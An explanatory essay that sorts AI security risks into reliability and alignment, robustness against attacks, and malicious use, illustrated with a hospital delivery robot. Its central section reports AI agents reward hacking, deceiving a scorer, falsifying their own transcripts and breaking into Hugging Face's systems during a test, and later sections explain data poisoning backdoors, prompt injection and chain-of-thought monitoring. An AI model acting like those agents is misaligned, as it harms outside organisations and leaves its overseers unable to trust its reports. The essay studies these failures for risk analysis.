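# AI security risks in three areas: reliable and value-aligned systems, robustness against attacks, and protection against malicious use

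## What counts as an AI security risk, and the three areas

An artificial intelligence (AI) security risk is a way an AI system may cause or suffer harm, with or without an attacker. An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and equipment it works through. Examples include a program that reads X-rays and the computer that drives a self-driving car. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or moving a robot, with limited supervision.

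The harm can be digital or physical. Digital harm affects data, accounts, money or computer services, as when a patient file leaks or a booking system stops responding. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to things. AI agents can cause either kind. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' account of guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026, reports an official example of each: an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions, and an agent that moves physical actuators (such as motors and valves) in unauthorised ways.

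These risks fall into three areas. The first is reliable and value-aligned systems. A system is reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions of use, including unfamiliar conditions that nobody deliberately created. It is value-aligned if it pursues what its developers, users or society intend. The second area is robustness against attacks, or adversarial robustness, which means that a system keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, training data or components. The third is protection against malicious use, which deals with people who deliberately use an AI system to harm others. In these cases, the system often works exactly as designed.

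A hospital might use an AI model to control a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The model can read the pharmacy's records to check what each patient is due, and the hospital has set it a target number of deliveries per hour. One afternoon the robot falls behind and skips matching packages to patients' wristbands. It meets the target, but a patient swallows someone else's pills. This is a failure of alignment, because the robot pursued the delivery target at the expense of the care the hospital wanted. If someone sticks a doctored label on a package and the robot takes it to the wrong ward, that is a failure of robustness. If the label was only smudged, the same mistake is a failure of reliability. Malicious use can happen even when the system works correctly, as when an employee who is allowed to ask the model about stock and delivery times uses its accurate answers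 to plan a theft of opioids.

Many specialists would call only some of these risks "security" and the rest "safety", but they disagree on which. R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential* counts unintentional failures among the security risks to AI systems, including reward hacking (scoring well on a training goal without doing what the goal was for). The University of California's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity uses the word more broadly, to include disinformation campaigns and new forms of warfare, according to Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. "Safety" has been used just as loosely. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security and criminal misuse central to its work. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes the renaming as proof that the two English words mean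 different things, and complains that Chinese engineers have only one word, *anquan*, for both. The confusion predates AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistent and overlapping definitions among them. In practice, two tests are enough to classify most risks.

### The intent test

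The intent test classifies a risk by whether anyone meant harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks.

They explain the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. Noise may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob receives *m′* and runs the same formula. If CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, something changed on the way. But if an eavesdropper, Eve, replaces the message with her own *m′*, she can compute CRC(*m′*) with the same formula and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*,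 *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but she cannot produce the matching code without *k*.

The hospital could make the same mistake as Alice. A check digit on each label would catch most smudges, and a forger would simply print a valid check digit. A code computed with a key that stays in the pharmacy would expose the forgery. The checksum is a perfectly good defence, but against chance, and a test that shows how well it copes with noise gives no hint of how it fares against Eve. (Engineers accordingly tend to judge accidents by the average case and attacks by the worst.)

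Others also sort by intent because of this practical difference. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, puts attacks and harmful misuse in one category and unintentional failures under reliability. It explains that quality assurance and threat modelling are different disciplines. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. In its training material, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, also separates unintentional AI incidents, such as data drift and user error, from intentional ones, such as data poisoning and hidden backdoors.

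The opioid theft is a security problem if intent is the test, because the employee meant harm. Lin and colleagues appear to agree, since they list intentional misuse of chatbots to generate disinformation or malicious code as a security concern. But their formal definition covers only attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and an employee who types ordinary questions into a model that answers them attacks none of these. The gap is easy to miss because their example of deliberate misuse also involves an attack on the system: someone gets past a model's safety filters and then has it write malicious code.

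Intent can also be hard to establish. Control Global, a trade publication for industrial engineers, notes that a sophisticated cyberattack may look like an equipment malfunction, as the sabotage software Stuxnet did. Some users also feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, without meaning harm. Established security practice does not require malice either. Control Global quotes a definition of a cyber incident from the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor of Congress, that covers breaches "whether resulting from malicious activity or not".

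### The target test

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, while security means protecting the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Zhao borrows a shorter version from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system, but adds that this is not a complete definition. Qi and colleagues mention malicious actors in their account of security, but they treat intent as a separate dimension.

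Security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An outsider breaches it by coaxing the robot's model into reciting pharmacy records, or by recovering private training data from a model's answers. Integrity means that data stay unaltered and that the system works without unauthorised manipulation. The doctored label violates it, and so does data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Availability means that the service stays up. Someone who floods the robot's model with dummy requests until the robot stands idle attacks availability without reading or changing any records.

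Qi and colleagues place jailbreaks under integrity. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Critics have questioned why jailbreaks matter, since the bomb-making advice that jailbroken models gave was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is itself a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the advice is useless and the safety consequences are moderate for now. This argument was sensible in 2024 and still holds up, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models were.

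A single event can be both a security failure and a safety failure. When the robot follows the doctored label, the system's integrity is compromised first, which is a security failure. The patient then gets the wrong medicine and is harmed, which is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe this causal chain and conclude that security is often a precondition of safety.

The target test does not clearly classify malicious use as a safety or a security risk. Qi and colleagues say that malicious use directly opposes the objective of safety, since the AI system ends up harming the world. They give security the narrower task of protecting the safeguards against users who try to get round them. So the employee's theft is a safety matter if the model simply answers, and also a security matter if the employee has to jailbreak the model first. Zhao reasons from the same two directions of harm but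 lists misuse among the things that security must resist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to use a version of the target test. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of AI incident. In cybersecurity incidents, AI is "the object" because someone compromises its confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them against its operator's wishes. In AI-induced incidents, AI is "the subject". The slides put malicious use, such as helping a criminal with a bioweapon, in this category rather than under cybersecurity, along with malfunctions such as hallucination and reward hacking. At the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*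 (Nelson, 2026) listed three roles that AI can play in an incident (victim, deceiver and force-multiplier) and marked only the victim role as meeting the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident.

Even in this division, the categories overlap. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but they classify it as misuse when a threat actor uses distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers) to make an uncensored version. The two acts may look much alike to the developer.

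| Hospital case | Intent test | Target test |
|---|---|---|
| Robot skips a check to meet its target | Safety | Safety |
| Doctored label misleads the robot | Security | Security for the manipulation, safety for the patient's injury |
| Employee uses the model to plan a theft | Security | Usually safety, with a security side if the employee breaks a safeguard |

Neither test produces the three areas alone, but together they nearly do. If nobody intends harm and nobody compromises the system, the risk concerns reliability and alignment. If someone intends harm, the risk concerns robustness when they manipulate the system, and malicious use when they use it without altering it. The remaining case is an accidental failure of the system's own defences, as when a technician's mistake exposes the pharmacy records to the internet. This fits best under reliability because nobody caused it deliberately,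 though a hospital's security staff would certainly expect to be told.

### Cybersecurity policy and ethics policy

Governments and organisations have two older bodies of rules that might cover these risks. One is cybersecurity policy, the laws, standards and institutions that protect information systems. It includes vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a weakness report it to those who can fix it, and incident response, the procedures for detecting, containing and reporting a breach.

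Ethics policy consists of the principles, impact assessments, review bodies and related rules that determine which aims and effects of AI are acceptable. At the hospital, a security tester would try to forge a label, while an ethics committee could ask whether a robot that handles medicines should have an hourly target at all.

Security and safety can depend on each other. *Security‑First AI* (2025) treats security as the foundation of safety and ethics measures, partly because openness about a model, which ethics guidelines often favour, may give attackers useful information. This is a reason to secure the system early, but it doesn't help decide what the system should be for.

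The area a problem is assigned to affects who is responsible for it. Qi and colleagues outline the legal position in the United States, with caveats because the law is unsettled. A company that installs no safeguards could be liable when its model fails and causes tangible harm. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed its safeguards, the causal link between the company and the harm may be broken. In the hospital example, treating the problem as a malfunction shifts attention to the manufacturer and whoever set the delivery target, while treating it as an attack shifts attention to the forger.

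It also affects what people test. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have mitigated every hazard they identified. An attacker who bypasses the signature check on software updates could invalidate that claim by changing how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who think only of hazards would ask whether the list is complete, and might never ask for evidence about signatures or suppliers. Something similar happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022.

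A 2022 US law would generally require covered operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours, but the rule implementing it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The October guidance from NIST and two security agencies covers a different event, the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. (The agencies write "SI control incident" because an executive order has them say "super intelligence" for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) According to National Law Review, a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system of any kind or the information in it, whereas a control incident originates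 from the AI system. The two can overlap, as when a rogue agent breaks into another organisation's computers.

The guidance calls for notifying parties whose systems an agent has compromised, but following it is voluntary. It also classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a robot following commands hidden in a doctored label would not count as a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder objects that the practices mainly address agent developers and leave out the affected organisations. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his example supports his objection. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after one breach by its agents.

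## Reliable and value-aligned systems

A hospital robot can give a patient the wrong pills because it misreads a smudged label, which is a reliability failure, or because it skips the wristband check to meet its target, which is an alignment failure. Training on smudged labels would help with the first problem but not the second. The robot that skips checks already reads labels well enough, and making it more skilled would mostly help it find more checks to skip.

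It can be hard to tell from outside which failure has occurred. A Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), describes several cases that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. In one test, Claude had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude went to the website with the real form and submitted that instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final confirmation, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more screen to appear.

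The Haiku case looks like a misunderstanding, which would make it a reliability problem. The other case looks more like a system that treats finishing the task as its goal. But Anthropic warned that nobody can reliably determine a model's motives from its own explanations. It judged the consequences of all these episodes to be minimal.

### When a system cannot do the task consistently

A model learns its behaviour from examples and is most reliable on cases that resemble them. Its training doesn't guarantee a sensible response to other cases. If the hospital switches to a new wristband design, the robot may still read names correctly, or it may mistake the ward number for a patient number without signalling any doubt. Engineers can't tell which will happen from its record on the old wristbands. They use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of change, in which the conditions of use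 move away from the conditions of training.

Driverless cars have had physical failures of roughly this kind. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software could steer them into chains, gates and similar barriers. The reported collisions happened at low speed and injured nobody. Waymo had already installed a software update to correct the problem by the time it filed the recall.

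An AI system's good results on hard cases are poor evidence of how it will handle cases that look easy. The inference is much stronger for people, since we would expect a driver who can handle a busy junction to notice a gate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", with the same systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

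Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A system that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the same task about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about 37% of the time. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may base another fifty actions on one mistake.

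The formula is a useful warning, but steps in real tasks are not independent, as it assumes, partly because an agent can notice and repair its errors. If the 99% system catches nine in ten of its own mistakes before they do any damage, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study that introduced a widely used measure of agents' abilities, attributes recent gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But leading systems still recover poorly from basic errors in longer workflows, according to Bengio and colleagues.

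Errors can also spread. If the robot starts its round with the wrong patient number, it may carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong person.

Failures cluster in particular tasks. If half of all tasks are easy, with no risk of error, and half are hard, with a 2% risk at each step, the average success rate is still 99% per step. Over 100 steps, the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed about 13% of the time, so the overall success rate is 57%, rather than the 37% predicted by applying the 99% average to every task. But users with hard tasks are much less likely to succeed than either average suggests.

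METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has evidence of this clustering. Its main measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each one takes a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length (90 minutes to three hours), GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

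When this model fails, running it again will often produce the same failure, so its runs are not independent like tosses of a fair coin.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most uses, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For GPT-5 that was about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the model had faced a constant risk of failure per minute, the two horizons would differ by a factor of ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, and the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. The real gap is wider because the model fails some quite short tasks and completes some long ones.

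An 80% success rate would also be too low for a hospital robot. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The constant-risk formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about two minutes, but the formula already overestimated the horizon at 80%.

Newer models do far better than GPT-5. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. But its tasks are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, and they don't measure how a robot would perform on a hospital ward.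 METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

### When a system pursues the wrong aim

Misalignment doesn't require anyone to give a system a bad goal. It can begin with a reasonable goal that is hard to measure. (Developers, users and society may also disagree about the goal, and whose intention should prevail is an ethical question.)

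The hospital wants the right medicine to reach the right patient promptly. A computer can't easily score that, so the developers choose a proxy, which is something close to the goal that a computer can count, such as deliveries per hour. They then train the robot's model by reinforcement learning. The model tries various actions, a program scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The procedure uses only the score, so anything the hospital cares about that isn't scored, such as the wristband check, has no effect on what the model learns.

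At first this may do no harm, because a clumsy robot can raise its score only by finding its way around the building, which the hospital also wants. Once the robot is good enough to discover that a round is quicker without wristband checks, skipping them earns a higher score, and training makes the robot more likely to skip them again. The proxy matched the goal over the range of behaviour the developers had seen, but training for a higher score has now pushed the robot's behaviour outside that range.

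Developers have known about reward hacking for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI player learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. Most hacks OpenAI sees today are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but hacks have become more elaborate as models have improved. In one recent case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

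The scale of modern training makes such shortcuts hard to catch. Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge quantities of text, then undergo reinforcement learning. As gains from the first stage have slowed, companies have put more effort into the second. They now run tens of thousands of exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of reporting by *Fortune*. People can see scores rise without seeing how the model earned them.

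Scoring rules can also make cheating the rational choice. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI scored one of its tests in July 2026. By their reading, an agent that couldn't solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and *q* is the chance that a cheat goes undetected, then admitting failure scores 0 and cheating scores *q* on average, so cheating is better for any *q* above 0. If detection carried a penalty *c*, cheating would score *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, and would be worthwhile only when *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9, cheating would have to go undetected more than nine times in ten.

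The other remedy is to reward honesty. If a model receives some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, cheating is worthwhile only if it is expected to score more than that credit, rather than more than zero. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that give this credit. Knox thinks the scoring was probably one cause of what the agents did in July. A test score doesn't in itself train a model, so the scoring of that one test can't have caused the habit, but agents that had learned similar habits in training had no reason to stop.

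### How narrow training can spread bad behaviour

Training that rewards a model for cheating at one exercise can also change its behaviour on other tasks, because the same internal parameters produce its behaviour on all of them. When training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour across a broad range of situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

In a test, Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes that let it collect the reward without doing the work. Financiarul reports that, after repeated rewards for these shortcuts, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Anthropic later found that even innocuous-looking training texts could make a small research model misbehave in many ways. However, Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes"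 sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) notes that the company deliberately chose conditions that favoured this result and never put the model into use.

These settings are artificial. Anthropic knew where the loopholes were, kept rewarding the model for using them, and then observed the damage in simulations. Such an experiment can show that the mechanism works, but not how often ordinary training triggers it.

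OpenAI's records from a real training run partly answer the objection. The company reviewed a run that contributed to one of its internal research models and found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code, and to probe the limits of the tools, had become more frequent as training went on. The training then reinforced these attempts. OpenAI also found rare cases of agents contacting one another without permission, and it believes this behavior came from exercises that taught agents to work together. The model later broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to this.

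### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on several of its models. Each task gives an agent software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

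Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in roughly 30% to 40% of them, the specified weakness can't be used in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks the company was using. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a shared internal service where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

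OpenAI later invited three outside investigators to study what had happened, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

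Within hours of opening the board, the agents had found a way to work out any flag. They could have submitted their answers and stopped, but some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents then joined projects to deceive the scorer by learning how it worked, swapping the target software for an easier version, or falsifying the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents on the board were helping to get further into its systems.

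The safeguards that should have contained the agents failed at several points, first at OpenAI and then at Hugging Face. The agents obtained some credentials and a limited amount of private data. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then it had pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained full control of one cluster of computers. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the two intrusions the next day.

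In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main reason for the attack given in the agents' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, was to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, described the attack as a search for the answers to the test, and OpenAI's August account still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

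The investigators took 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and had an AI model label every reason each one gave. Ninety-seven mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding a solution or other agents' attempts, 66 mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The two accounts overlap a good deal, and the investigators admit that the motives were often hard to separate. Their conclusion still fits the sequence of events better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and could already produce the flag.

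The agents kept attacking a company for days to get past a scorer that they had read about in a paper. OpenAI's version of the test did not have that scorer and checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This was a failure of alignment, although a false belief contributed to it. The agents were highly competent and often recognised that they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. A few agents refused, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private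 data.

The agents showed little sign of malice towards people. They falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had, but the examples the investigators found were small trials of a technique meant for the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was also sure that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The apparent lack of malice is reassuring, but it also suggests that systems can do this much damage without intending harm.

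The investigation has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. The broad sequence of events is well supported, since OpenAI's separate account agrees with it and Hugging Face had its own records. I would put less weight on the exact percentages for motives, which nobody checked in detail.

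### What tests can show

A developer that doubts a model can decline to release it. Financiarul reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. Tests can provide grounds for such a decision. They are most informative when a system fails, because a failure shows that the model can overstep its limits, even if the test is artificial.

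A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without breaking its limits. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. In a deployment of 30,000 agents, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean about 90 failures. The agents in July were also not independent. One left a note that the others learned from, which testing agents one at a time would have missed.

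A single incident, like the one at Delangue's company, also can't establish a probability of future catastrophes, high or low. Delangue puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe "near zero", but Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly treats this as his personal estimate.

Results also depend heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Critics of artificial tests could fairly cite this as proof that a bare model in a laboratory looks much more dangerous than the product people use. But developers also use models in internal testing, where these protections may be absent. The July agents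 were running in the laboratory without them when they broke into a real company.

The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, when they tested 11 reasoning models from six families on more than 1,000 invented scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a realistic role, such as a research or trading agent, and an opportunity to deceive someone, exploit a badly designed reward or undermine its supervisors. The prompts never use words such as "test" or "benchmark". The researchers assess the model's visible answer and its reasoning with separate checklists.

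Kumarage and colleagues detected risky behaviour in 14.45% of cases for the best model and 72.72% for the worst. Newer generations did much better than older ones. This could mean that developers have made them safer, but Kumarage and colleagues suspect that newer models may also be better at recognising an evaluation. Their results are consistent with both explanations. If a model misbehaves in 20% of real cases but recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate will be 5%, the same as for a model that has truly improved from 20% to 5%.

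Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that something would score them, and thought about it constantly. This made them behave worse, because they were trying to satisfy an imaginary scorer rather than impress a human judge. OpenAI calls this metagaming. Developers therefore can't assume that test results are always too favourable, and they can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed margin.

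Reading a model's chain of thought can help explain its behaviour, although earlier studies have found that the stated reasoning doesn't always match what drives the model's actions. This method worked surprisingly well in July. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to write them with a reader in mind.

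OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought but wasn't running them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors knowing about the incident, so they have not yet been shown to work on a failure that nobody has seen before.

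## Robustness against attacks

If one label design in a million makes the hospital robot take a package to the wrong ward, the robot will make about ten mistakes in ten million ordinary deliveries. Most hospitals would consider that an excellent record. But an attacker who finds one of these designs can print it on every package, and the same robot will then fail every time.

Reliability tests measure how likely a system is to fail on an input from ordinary use (the average case), but security depends on whether an attacker can supply any input that makes it fail (the worst case). More reliability testing therefore doesn't establish that a system is secure. Suppose a system that reads delivery labels handles three million random deliveries without a mistake. This would be good evidence that its failure rate is below one in a million. But if there are ten billion possible labels, all equally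 likely, a rate just under that limit would still mean that the system fails on nearly ten thousand of them. Attackers don't have to find these labels by luck, because they can use the model's answers to guide their search.

Every system fails against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model that states the limits of what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker who can swap the pills inside a package does not need a deceptive label.

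### What the attacker can reach

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a common vocabulary for threat models. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals are to break confidentiality (which the taxonomy calls privacy), integrity or availability. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, enabling misuse, which covers jailbreaks.

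| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it breaks | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | Integrity or availability | Checking the origin and content of the data |
| Evasion | Control of an input to the finished model | Integrity | Training on manipulated inputs |
| Extraction | The ability to query the model | Confidentiality | Privacy-preserving training, limits on queries |
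| Prompt injection | Control of text the model will read | Any of the three | Limits on what the system may do |

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but engineers test against white-box attacks because a defence that withstands them doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

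The taxonomy leaves out ordinary inaccuracy and conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. A hospital that prepared only for the attacks in the table could still lose its pharmacy records to an attacker with a stolen password.

### Tampering with the training data

Data poisoning can happen before the hospital buys the robot. The crudest kind makes a model worse at everything, which engineers usually notice as soon as they measure its accuracy. A more careful attacker makes the model wrong about a few chosen cases, or installs a backdoor that leaves its behavior normal until a particular trigger appears. If some training photographs show a green dot on the label and are tagged "wristband matches", the robot may learn that a green dot means a match. It will still pass the usual tests, because the labels in those tests have no green dots.

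Language models are exposed to data poisoning because their developers collect text from a vast number of websites that no single organisation controls. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, so a larger dataset would require a larger attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what they describe as the largest experiments of their kind. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant, whereas a fixed percentage would have required about 43 times as many documents for the largest dataset as for the smallest.

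Poisoned documents also become harder to filter out if their number stays the same while the dataset grows, because their share shrinks. Vassilev and colleagues note that cleaning a dataset works best when the poison makes up a relatively large share of it. However, the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained is small by the standards of today's leading systems. They also put the poison into the training data themselves, so their results don't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get the same documents past a developer's checks.

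One of those checks is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A dataset's publisher can release the hashes so that developers notice if someone has since replaced a web page with a malicious one. The hashes won't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher hashed it.

Another defence gives a mathematical guarantee. Engineers split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A poisoned document can then corrupt only the model that learned from it. If 40 of 50 models vote for one answer and ten for another, an attacker has to switch at least 15 votes to force a tie, so 14 poisoned documents can't change the result. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Vassilev and colleagues consider applying such methods to very large models an open challenge.

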